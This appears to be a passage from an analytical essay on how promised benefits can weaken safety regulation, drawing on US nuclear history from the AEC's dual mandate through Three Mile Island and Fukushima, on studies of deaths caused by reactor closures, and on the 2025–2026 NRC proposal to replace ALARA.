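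Bostrom and colleagues recommend that groups in this position defer to a shared decision, such as a majority vote. With ten independent groups, the chance that six or more would wrongly approve the harmful project is about three in a million. Biologists made such a decision in 1974, when they paused some genetic-engineering experiments until they could agree on guidelines. But a vote among the groups able to do the work may favour going ahead, because people who thought the work was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to do it.

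Conformity also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following their principle of conformity throughout history would have done more good than harm, since dissenters often brought about progress that their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. The historical record is a good reason not to require a vote on every unpopular experiment, but it is a weaker guide to actions that could cause a global catastrophe, because one mistake could outweigh the benefits of many successes.

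### Why promises grow

Competition for funding can also inflate the expected benefit. Suppose two laboratories with equally good proposals apply for a $1 million grant, so each has a 50% chance. If one doubles its promised benefits and raises its chance to 80%, it gains $300,000 on average. If it fails to deliver years later, it might have a 50% chance of losing $200,000 in other funding, an expected loss of only $100,000. When both laboratories exaggerate, each again has a 50% chance, but the funder now expects twice the benefit that either can deliver. A regulator who believed these claims would accept twice as much expected harm.

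Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how claims about the future affect how technology develops. One of them, Harro van Lente, described how promises turn into requirements. Once funders and competitors act on a promise, the people who made it have to try to fulfill it, and others join in for fear of being left behind.

Private investment creates similar pressure. A venture capital fund would earn more on average from ten startups that each had a one-in-ten chance of returning $300 million than from ten that each reliably returned $20 million. Founders who want its money therefore have a reason to say their market will be enormous. In March 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 80 times its revenue for the previous year. Trout points out that startups can lose their backers if they grow more slowly than they promised, so falling behind may worry their managers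 more than a rare disaster.

Trout adds that technology founders tend to be unusually optimistic, and that the company willing to build the most powerful AI fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Rare catastrophes do not correct such a mistake as quickly as frequent accidents would. He bases this argument mainly on research on entrepreneurs and auctions, and does not measure how AI founders estimate risk.

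Large promises are sometimes true, and a laboratory that expects to apply for many more grants has a reason to protect its credibility. Experienced funders can also discount applicants' claims. But if they halve every claim, an honest laboratory that promises a benefit of 100 gets credit for only 50, and it has to promise 200 to get credit for 100.

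## Did the promise of cheap nuclear power weaken reactor safety regulation?

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a dual mandate to help private companies build nuclear power plants and to regulate the safety of those plants. The AEC also continued to make nuclear weapons, and it kept all three jobs until January 1975. Historians have since read its internal papers and can compare what officials knew about reactor accidents with what they told everyone else.

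Walker and Wellock (2010) judge in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the three duties "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency. Both men worked as historians for the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but they often criticize the AEC harshly.

### How cheap did anyone expect it to be?

Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told science writers in 1954 that the next generation could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Critics have quoted him ever since as proof of wild promises about nuclear power. Defenders of the industry answer that he meant fusion, which the AEC was then studying in secret, rather than fission, the splitting of atoms that powers existing reactors.

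Wellock, writing for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Too Cheap to Meter*, found no sign in Strauss's papers that he was secretly referring to fusion. His staff's notes for the speech dealt with the civilian reactor programme. When radio reporters asked him a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", he repeated the prediction and said the day might be close. A year later he described fusion as a very distant prospect. He therefore probably meant fission, but he had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself. Power companies disliked the phrase, and one executive called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill.

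Utilities expected nuclear plants to cost more than coal plants for years to come, and forecasts of energy demand showed no immediate need for them. According to Walker and Wellock, the government was in a hurry to develop nuclear power mostly because it feared losing prestige to Britain and the Soviet Union, and because it wanted to show that the technology behind the bomb could also do good. One AEC commissioner warned in 1953 that countries short of energy would move closer to the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race".

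These hopes shaped how officials talked about safety. In 1955 Willard Libby, another commissioner, said the great hazard was that the benefit would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". This is a clear example of benefit framing, because the danger he named was to the industry. The AEC's leaders also thought a serious accident could destroy the industry, so their wish to promote it gave them a reason to care about safety.

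### A permit near Detroit

The first hard test of the AEC's dual mandate came in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it burns. The site was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, told the AEC that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It wanted the AEC to do more experiments with breeders.

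In June, while the AEC was still reviewing the application, Strauss let slip to a congressional committee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony in August. The AEC then refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. In August the commissioners voted three to one to approve a conditional construction permit. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

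Vance was candid, at least in private. He described a higher tolerance for uncertainty and gave his reason, and a government may make that trade-off. The AEC staff's reasoning was weaker. They were more hopeful about the reactor than the panel was because the company had promised to carry out tests, but a promise of future tests is not evidence about the danger. The panel had offered the safer alternative of experimenting first, and the majority turned it down for the sake of speed. The AEC also withheld the report, which kept the people of Michigan from contesting the decision, so the permit clearly fails the third check, on disclosure.

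The company still needed a second licence to run the plant, so the AEC could have stopped the project later, but only after the utilities had spent a great deal of money. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966 without a harmful release of radiation. Neither the accident nor the lack of casualties shows whether the commissioners were right ten years earlier.

### The 1957 accident study and the limit on liability

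Before deciding whether to help insure reactors, Congress wanted to know how bad an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission had Brookhaven National Laboratory study the question and published the results in March 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. The scientists imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough to generate 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. According to a later summary in Time magazine, the worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

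Nobody could calculate how likely a major reactor accident was. Wellock (2021) explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC polled experts and settled on about one chance in a million for each year a reactor runs. The AEC conceded that no one would ever know the exact figure.

Companies also thought a disaster very unlikely, but they were unwilling to bear the financial risk themselves. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government provided more cover. In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability for an accident to the total of $560 million. That was 8% of the worst-case property damage in WASH-740. Senator Clinton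 Anderson had chosen the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check".

The limit on liability had its main effect before plants were built. Fear of liability was holding companies back, as it should when a danger is large and poorly understood, and Congress removed that deterrent to get plants built. Once a plant was running, the limit may have changed little, since a utility could not lose more than it owned anyway.

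The act also did some good for safety. It gave victims a fund to claim from. Anderson attached clauses that made the ACRS a permanent legal body, opened its licensing reports to the public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all of these clauses but accepted them to get the insurance.

By the three checks, 1957 was one of the AEC's better years. It published frightening estimates of the harm a major reactor accident could cause and admitted that it could not measure the probability of one. It did less well at considering alternatives. The government had no pressing need for the electricity, so if insurers would not fully cover a large reactor near a city, it could have waited, or kept plants small and remote while engineers gained experience.

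### The study that the AEC did not publish

In 1964 Chet Holifield, a leading member of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked the AEC to update WASH-740 before Congress voted on extending the Price-Anderson Act. Some AEC officials expected more favorable results because engineers had learned a lot since 1957. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992) reconstructed what happened next from the minutes and letters.

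Reactors had become larger, so they held more radioactive material. The Brookhaven team assumed that the core melted at a plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity, the safety equipment failed, and a large hole opened in the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor. One estimate was 45,000 deaths. Radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and the damage could reach $17 billion. When AEC staff complained that these assumptions ignored new safety equipment, the scientists answered that nobody had proved it would work.

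The AEC then hired a company to estimate the probability. Its analysts had records from about 1,500 reactor-years of operation and reported, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. They could not set a lower limit because reactors had so little operating history. If the true rate were one in 500, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/500)^1,500, or about 5%. The records were therefore not enough to show that the rate was low. A second estimate, based partly on expert judgment, put the chance as low as one in a billion.

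The two figures differ by a factor of two million. If each is treated as the chance of the worst accident, the first implies 90 expected deaths per reactor per year, and the second implies one expected death per reactor about every 22,000 years. Whether the benefits of nuclear power justified the risk depended on where the true figure lay in that range.

If the AEC assumed that containment would hold, its estimate of the damage outside the plant would be so small that Congress might see no need for Price-Anderson. But assuming that containment would fail would frighten the public and help the coal industry, which was campaigning against nuclear power. An official in the division that promoted reactors warned that opponents would ignore any statement about how unlikely the worst case was. Clifford Beck, the regulatory official in charge, showed the drafts to an industry committee, whose members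 urged him to keep the results from the public.

One commissioner, John Palfrey, at first wanted to publish. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities while defending Price-Anderson, in effect telling the public that the risk was small enough to impose on large populations but too large for manufacturers to bear. He lost the argument, and in June 1965 Congress learned from a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than estimated in 1957, but received no figures. Palfrey later told an opponent of nuclear power that no new report existed. The AEC released the drafts only in 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

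Walker thinks that scientists lost little, because the update contained no breakthrough in method, and that the AEC had good reason to expect opponents to exploit the worst-case figures. But he concludes that the agency's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". The evidence supports him. Brookhaven's scientists did not lower their estimates to please anyone, but their superiors distorted the work in presenting it, consulting the industry about unfavourable findings while hiding them from the people who would live near the reactors.

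### Would the emergency cooling work?

Utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967, many of them several times larger than any then running. In the same years, experts realised that a molten core in such a large plant might break through the containment building. From then on, public safety depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which is meant to flood the reactor with water if a burst pipe lets the normal coolant escape.

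The AEC had tested these systems very little. A test reactor in Idaho was years behind schedule, partly because the contractor managed it badly and partly because the AEC changed the design. Money was also short, and as federal budgets tightened, the AEC moved safety funds to the commercial breeder reactor that it and the Joint Committee wanted. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, said the breeder would bring "an essentially unlimited energy supply". Spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. The link between a promised benefit and weaker safety work is unusually direct here, although the Idaho reactor would have run late anyway.

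In late 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four small tests with an electrically heated model of a reactor core, nine inches long instead of the usual twelve feet. Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break as the original coolant. The model was a poor copy of a real plant because it had one cooling loop where commercial reactors had two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. But nobody had predicted the result, and that failure cast doubt on the computer programs engineers used to show that real plants were safe.

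Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had a separate worry about the metal tubes around the fuel. Manufacturers claimed that the tubes would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but tests at Oak Ridge found that they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950. If the tubes shattered, the core could collapse into a mass that water could not cool.

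The AEC's head of regulation asked Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer and former chairman of the ACRS, to lead a review. Hanauer soon learned that budget cuts would soon eliminate the jobs of eight of the twelve Idaho researchers working on the supporting tests, and that the contractor had already dismantled the test model. Most of his group thought the cooling designs were cautious enough. A minority argued that the computer programs were unproven on key points and that only more experiments could settle the matter.

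Senior officials kept the test results from the public and, at first, from the Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* broke the story in May 1971. Three weeks later, without waiting for Hanauer's group to finish, the AEC issued interim rules, including a 2,300-degree limit on fuel tube temperature. Walker finds that the timing was mainly political. More than fifty plant applications were pending, some regions were short of electricity, Congress was about to hold hearings, and President Nixon had just announced his support for the breeder.

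The rules placed real demands on the industry. They required manufacturers to assume that emergency water would be lost while the reactor was still venting steam, as had happened in Idaho, and they forced some plants to reduce power, by 7% or 8% at two reactors in Florida. But the AEC was more confident that the rules were sufficient than its evidence justified. The head of safety research at Oak Ridge wrote that his staff doubted whether a 2,300-degree limit would always keep the tubes from becoming brittle.

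Public hearings on the rules began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, a letter to the AEC's chairman, Siess (1972) declined to let any member of the safety panel take part in person, explaining that the panel gave advice only in written consensus reports. As a result, members did not testify about their individual doubts. Opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position, and testimony showed that its experts were divided. The final rule made modest changes, such as lowering the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees.

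The doubters had identified a real gap in knowledge, and the final rule moved in their direction. Walker adds that the open questions about emergency cooling later proved solvable, so the managers who expected this were also right. But in 1971 they had no evidence for the assurance they gave the public. The AEC used the unfavourable results to tighten its rules only after trying to conceal them. Much of its ignorance resulted from its own decision to fund breeder reactors first.

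### The Rasmussen report

By 1972 the AEC badly needed a better answer to WASH-740, so it recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to estimate the probability of a major accident. Earlier attempts had gone poorly. General Electric had put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Hanauer called this "nonsense", and experts in three countries preferred figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Hanauer was also uneasy about the new study and asked whether the AEC dared to begin before it knew how to do the work.

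Rasmussen's team broke accidents down into chains of smaller failures. They began with an event such as a burst pipe, then drew branches for whether each safety system worked or failed. For each system they drew a "fault tree" that traced its failure back to pumps, valves and power supplies, whose failure rates they could estimate from experience. For example, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and each of two emergency pumps independently fails once in 100 attempts, the chance that the pipe bursts and both pumps fail is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in ten million per reactor-year.

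That last step assumes that the pumps fail independently. If a single fault, such as a fire, disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, the estimated probability rises about elevenfold, to roughly one in 900,000. In March 1975, a technician using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables and nearly disabled a reactor's safety equipment.

The AEC's leaders wanted a favorable result. One hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey, a former congressional aide who passionately supported nuclear power, said he would oppose the work if it showed even one death. He dropped his objections in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the probability of a meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million. Wellock notes that Rasmussen had done little of the detailed work by then. That September, Rasmussen told Congress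 to expect a report "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

In a draft finished in 1974, his team estimated the overall chance of an accident at one in 17,000 per reactor per year. Some officials expected America to build 1,000 reactors. At that rate, they would have an accident about every 17 years, instead of every 1,000 years under the old estimate of one in a million. The main causes were small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems, not the large pipe break that regulators had focused on. The team also found that most accidents would do little harm to the public.

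The estimate had therefore moved for a good reason, and in the direction its sponsors did not want. The summary, however, was a problem. Ramey had pushed for a comparison with everyday dangers, and the final version of October 1975 compared reactors with fires, dam failures, plane crashes and hurricanes. For 100 reactors, it put the yearly chance of an accident that would quickly kill 1,000 people at about one in a million, the same as for a meteorite. But the reactor figure came from a chain of uncertain estimates, whereas plane crashes are common enough to count. Critics also objected that the data did not support the comparisons and that the team had missed some ways a disaster could happen. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary, but it did not reject the method, which regulators still use.

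### Three Mile Island

Congress had by then split the AEC. A law passed in 1974 gave its promotional work to an energy research agency and its safety work to the NRC. Critics had long compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but safety was only part of the motive. Nixon proposed a new agency during the oil crisis partly to speed up the licensing of reactors. (The NRC is under similar pressure today, from a 2024 law and the 2025 presidential order, in a series of reforms that Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, trace back to 1979.)

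On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement on the Rasmussen summary, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and coolant drained from the reactor. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. About 144,000 people left their homes. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

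Rasmussen's team had warned about this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, but regulators and companies had paid little attention to such events. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together, so the evidence had no influence. Nothing suggests that the NRC hid it, or that hopes of cheap power stopped anyone from reading it.

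One accident is also evidence about the meltdown rate. If American plants had run for 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of a meltdown would have been about 3% at a rate of one in 17,000 per reactor-year, and 0.05% at a rate of one in a million. The accident was strong evidence against the older, more reassuring figure of one in a million, but it left the true rate very uncertain.

### Prestige, ignorance and industry pressure

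It is hard to blame everything on the dual mandate, because Three Mile Island happened under the NRC, which had no duty to promote reactors. Engineers in the 1960s also faced real uncertainty. Nobody could test a full-sized meltdown, and it was reasonable to license some plants before every question had an answer. Overwork also mattered. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%, so each person had nearly five times as much work.

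Uncertainty about emergency cooling is a poor explanation for the AEC's secrecy. If the AEC had only been unsure, it could have published the Idaho results and listed their weaknesses, as it eventually did. Uncertainty also does not explain why the AEC took money from the experiments that would have reduced it.

Industry influence explains part of the record. Manufacturers, unlike the public, saw the 1965 drafts. But the industry did not always get its way. The AEC informally barred reactors from city centres, and in 1971 it proposed cutting plants' permitted radiation releases by a factor of about 100 over the industry's protests, although most plants already released far less than the old limits allowed. One utility executive compared the licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition. Much of the pressure for speed came from the Joint Committee, whose leaders threatened in 1956 to have the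 government build reactors if companies were too slow.

Cold War prestige best explains the rush of the 1950s. It explains 1971 less well, when officials were worried about power shortages and the breeder reactor. Even where it applies, expected benefits may still have distorted the AEC's judgment, because prestige was also a hoped-for benefit. On balance, the promise of nuclear power seems to have harmed the AEC's honesty and research budget more than its written standards. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1997), a history of the early years, describes an agency trying to ensure safety without impeding the industry's growth. The AEC balanced these aims best when the public could see the evidence.

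### Japan and the accident that could not happen

Japan had little fuel of its own, and after the oil crisis of 1973 its governments treated nuclear power as a way out of dependence on imports. To win over the towns that would host reactors, officials and utilities gave assurances that a severe accident could not happen. This belief, which became known as the "safety myth", made it awkward to propose new safeguards, because anyone who did seemed to admit that the existing plants were not safe.

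The Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), stood about 10 metres above the sea, and its defences were designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a warning from government seismologists to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked a society of civil engineers to study the calculation method, and built nothing in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly 14 metres flooded the plant, knocked out nearly all its power and led to meltdowns in three reactors.

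In 2012, an independent inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The inquiry found that the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all electricity there, but had not made TEPCO act. Regulators had also asked the utilities to write the justification for not preparing for a long power failure. TEPCO resisted new rules because they might interrupt operations at its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. Later in 2012, the company admitted it had feared that new safeguards would make the public anxious and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement.

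This record is worse than the AEC's on all three checks. The utilities and regulators kept their estimate of the chance of a severe accident close to zero because they had promised it was that low. When a calculation contradicted the estimate, they kept the estimate and sent the calculation out for review. The AEC at least tightened its rules within months of the Idaho tests.

Japanese courts have been more forgiving. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, because the tsunami was larger than predicted and came from a different direction, so a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped it. In 2025 the court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, after lower courts had found the forecast too unreliable to require them to shut the plant down. These are serious points about legal guilt and the uncertainty of the 15.7-metre figure, but TEPCO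 had options besides a wall or a shutdown. It could have sealed the rooms that held its electrical equipment and put spare generators on higher ground without knowing exactly how high the water would come.

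## Can nuclear regulators give benefits too little weight?

After the Fukushima accident, Japan took all its reactors offline and kept most of them off for years. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. The shutdowns removed the danger of an accident at those plants, but both countries had to replace the electricity or go without it. A regulator who counts only the accidents that a shutdown prevents may choose the option that kills more people.

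Officials also have a reason to give benefits too little weight. They will face an inquiry if a reactor they licensed melts down, but not if people die of lung disease near a coal plant that a reactor could have replaced.

### Deaths from other sources of electricity

*What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (Ritchie, 2020) compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor generates about eight terawatt-hours a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, oil 18 and gas 3. Nuclear, wind and solar power each cause fewer than 0.1.

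Nuclear power's estimated death rate depends on how many deaths one attributes to Chernobyl. Ritchie counted fewer than 500 there and about 2,300 at Fukushima, where nearly all resulted from the strain of the evacuation. Lisbeth Gronlund, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the nuclear industry, estimated in 2011 that Chernobyl's radiation would eventually cause about 27,000 cancer deaths. Her estimate raises nuclear power's death rate about tenfold, to 0.3 deaths per terawatt-hour, still a ninth of the rate for gas.

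An average of past deaths can leave out the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet. But the world's reactors generate roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, so they would have to kill about 7,500 people a year to be as deadly as gas per unit of electricity.

The coal figure comes from a 2007 study of European power plants, and newer plants with better filters kill fewer people. The comparison also favours nuclear power only where coal, oil or gas would take its place, because wind and solar power are about as safe.

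### Studies of the closures

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, studied what happened when Japan replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose more in some regions than in others, and the researchers used these differences to estimate how much higher prices reduced electricity use and increased deaths in very cold weather. In 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, they attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. They put deaths from the Fukushima evacuation at 1,232. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that the government's campaigns to save electricity also raised mortality, especially on extremely hot days when people used less air conditioning.

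The comparison with the evacuation deaths is misleading, because closing other reactors could not undo an accident that had already happened. The deaths from high prices should be compared with the future accidents that the closures might have prevented. In 2011 nobody could be confident that such accidents would be few, because Japan's regulator had just shown that it did not enforce basic precautions. That was a good reason to inspect the plants, but a weaker reason to keep them shut for years.

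*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly power plant data and machine learning to estimate how plants would have run without the nuclear closures. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An earlier version estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and put the total cost of the phase-out at $12 billion a year. The published version lowered that cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, most of it still from pollution deaths. The study concluded that officials could justify the closures only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

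The main weakness of such a study is that it must estimate what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors, which nobody can observe. Supporters of the phase-out argue that it helped win political backing for wind and solar power, an effect that a model of how existing plants operate cannot capture. But Germany could have closed coal plants first as its renewable capacity grew, so the government probably still gave the benefits of nuclear power too little weight.

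These studies are about closing working reactors, so they do not show that stricter radiation rules lead to more deaths. Stricter rules would do that only if they prevented companies from building or running reactors that would replace more dangerous sources of power.

### New instructions for the US regulator

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The NRC (2026) says the resulting January 2025 update reaffirms the agency's focus on safety and recognises its role in enabling nuclear technology. Unlike the old dual mandate, this does not require the commission to promote the industry.

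In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which went further. It set a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050 and directed the commission to rewrite its regulations and reconsider both ALARA and the scientific model behind it.

### How the radiation model works

The model is called linear no-threshold because risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is too small to count. Regulators measure doses in rem, and a millirem is a thousandth of a rem. An American receives roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites a widely accepted estimate that each rem adds 0.0005 to a person's chance of dying from cancer:

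added risk = 0.0005 × dose in rem

A person who received 100 millirem a year, the legal limit for the public, from a nuclear plant would accumulate 7 rem over 70 years. That would add 0.35 percentage points to their chance of dying from cancer, which is otherwise about 20%.

By the same formula, if a million people each received one millirem, the expected number of extra deaths would be 0.5. About 200,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the difference. This is why scientists still argue about very low doses. Cells can repair some radiation damage, so the true risk may be lower than the formula's estimate. However, Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that two large, continuing studies of radiation workers have so far supported a linear relationship between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses.

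If every dose does some harm, it makes sense to reduce doses below the legal limit whenever the cost is reasonable, which is what ALARA requires. The commission's guidance values each person-rem avoided (one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to ten people) at $5,200. At 0.0005 deaths per rem, that is $10.4 million per death prevented, close to the value of a statistical life that Jones used. A $100,000 shield would be worth buying if it saved workers 30 person-rem, at about $3,300 per person-rem, but not if it saved only 10, at $10,000 per person-rem.

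The commission says that many companies spend far more than $5,200 per person-rem and have come to treat ALARA as a demand to keep reducing doses "without a reasonable stopping point", partly because they fear enforcement action. If so, these companies are too cautious. A plant that spent $52,000 per person-rem would pay about $104 million to prevent one expected death, and could probably save more lives by spending the money on something else.

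### What the July 2026 proposal would change

The proposal keeps the linear model as the best one available, although the commission says it would use only "selected aspects" of the model. The commission considered setting a dose below which it would assume no cancer risk, but decided the science did not support one. Its proposal cites a 2020 analysis concluding that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the yearly limit for workers.

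The proposal replaces ALARA with a "graded approach", in which set doses trigger set precautions. For example, as under existing rules, companies must train workers who expect to receive more than 100 millirem a year and monitor those who expect more than 500. Under planned guidance, a company could skip analysing doses to the public below 25 millirem a year. Above that level, it could decline further precautions that cost more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided.

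Nieh, the commission's chairman, said that its "radiation dose limits remain unchanged". This is true of the general limits for workers and the public, but the proposal would make it easier to exceed them and would relax several other standards:

| Standard | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit for the public | 100 millirem; some operators may apply for up to 500 | 100 millirem; any operator may apply for more, with no fixed maximum |
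| Yearly limit for workers | 5 rem, or up to 10 in exceptional cases | 5 rem, or up to 10 with less paperwork if the five-year total stays within 25 |
| Yearly dose to the public from radioactive releases to the air | 10 millirem | 25 millirem, or a higher level below 100 if reducing releases costs too much |
| People caring for radioactive patients in hospital | 0.5 rem | 2 rem |
| Doses below the limits | ALARA | Graded approach |

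Raising the standard for releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year would increase the added lifetime risk of fatal cancer from about 0.04% to 0.09% for someone exposed at the limit for 70 years. Most people would receive much less, since an earlier government study of 412 facilities found that most released too little to give anyone even 1 millirem a year.

The commission accepted comments until 31 August 2026. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that the commission expected to finish the rule within months. It appears not to have issued a final version by early December, so ALARA remains in force for its licensees.

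### Who supports the change

Nieh expects little to change at existing plants. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, he told reporters that designers of new reactors face "a moving target" because they do not know how much shielding inspectors will consider reasonable. The society, a professional association, has complained that companies often use ALARA to minimise doses instead of balancing costs against benefits. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects meaningful savings for utilities.

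The Union of Concerned Scientists told reporters that there was no technical or practical basis for changing how the commission uses either the model or ALARA. Zhang reported that one of the group's scientists, Chanese Forté, accused the government of serving companies that would profit from weaker rules. Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsored the ADVANCE Act, also opposes weakening standards "in the name of speed", according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026).

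Two radiation-safety experts who spoke to Nuclear News took intermediate positions. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agreed that companies misinterpret ALARA, but thought the savings would be "quite small" and could disappear if workers demanded higher pay for higher doses. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University supported the graded approach but objected to letting workers exceed the annual limit without considering their lifetime dose. She also worried that employers might reward workers for accepting more radiation.

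### Changes that affect accidents

ALARA mainly concerns the small doses that workers and neighbours receive while a plant runs normally. Removing it would probably have little effect on the chance of a meltdown. Reforms to how the commission reviews reactors and what accidents their equipment must withstand matter more for catastrophic risk.

The radiation proposal itself contains one of these. Before licensing a plant, the commission checks how much radiation a person near the site might receive in various accidents. It allows up to 25 rem in the most severe accident it considers, but only 2.5 or 6.3 rem in some more likely ones. The proposal would raise both lower limits to 10 rem. Under the linear model, the added risk of fatal cancer at the maximum allowed dose would be 0.5%, up from 0.125% or about 0.3%. The commission argues that these accidents are very unlikely and that enforcing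 the lower limits takes a lot of work and adds little safety.

Executive Order 14300 also gave the commission 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an old one may keep running. Faster reviews aren't necessarily worse, because long reviews waste some time. In May 2026 the NRC reported that it had renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under 12 months, its fastest renewal ever.

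The number of lives saved by starting a reactor sooner depends on which power source it replaces. At Ritchie's rates, starting a large reactor one year earlier would prevent about 200 deaths if it replaced coal, 22 if it replaced gas and almost none if it replaced wind or solar power. But a rushed review might miss a flaw that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a major accident in each of the reactor's 60 years. If such an accident killed 3,400 people, the worst case in the 1957 study, the flaw would cause about 20 expected deaths, nearly as many as replacing gas a year sooner would prevent.

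The commission has also moved to limit the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. The Atomic Energy Commission overrode the panel's warning about the Detroit reactor in 1956. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reproduces the commission's announcement that the panel will concentrate on new designs and important safety issues. The panel's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change, which will take effect 75 days after publication unless the commission receives significant objections. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter article for investors, reports that the rule would end the panel's mandatory review of 85 licence renewals.

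A small panel can reasonably spend most of its time on unfamiliar designs, but if it seldom examines ordinary plants, it is less likely to notice a pattern of malfunctions like the one regulators missed before Three Mile Island.

Another new rule lets companies support their applications with test results from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that companies must identify any differences from the tested reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Test data could make accident estimates more accurate, so this change may both speed up licensing and improve safety.

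### Electricity for AI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says its radiation rules need urgent reform, partly because of competition in energy-hungry technologies such as AI. McDermott likewise links Trump's plans for nuclear power to rising electricity demand from data centres.

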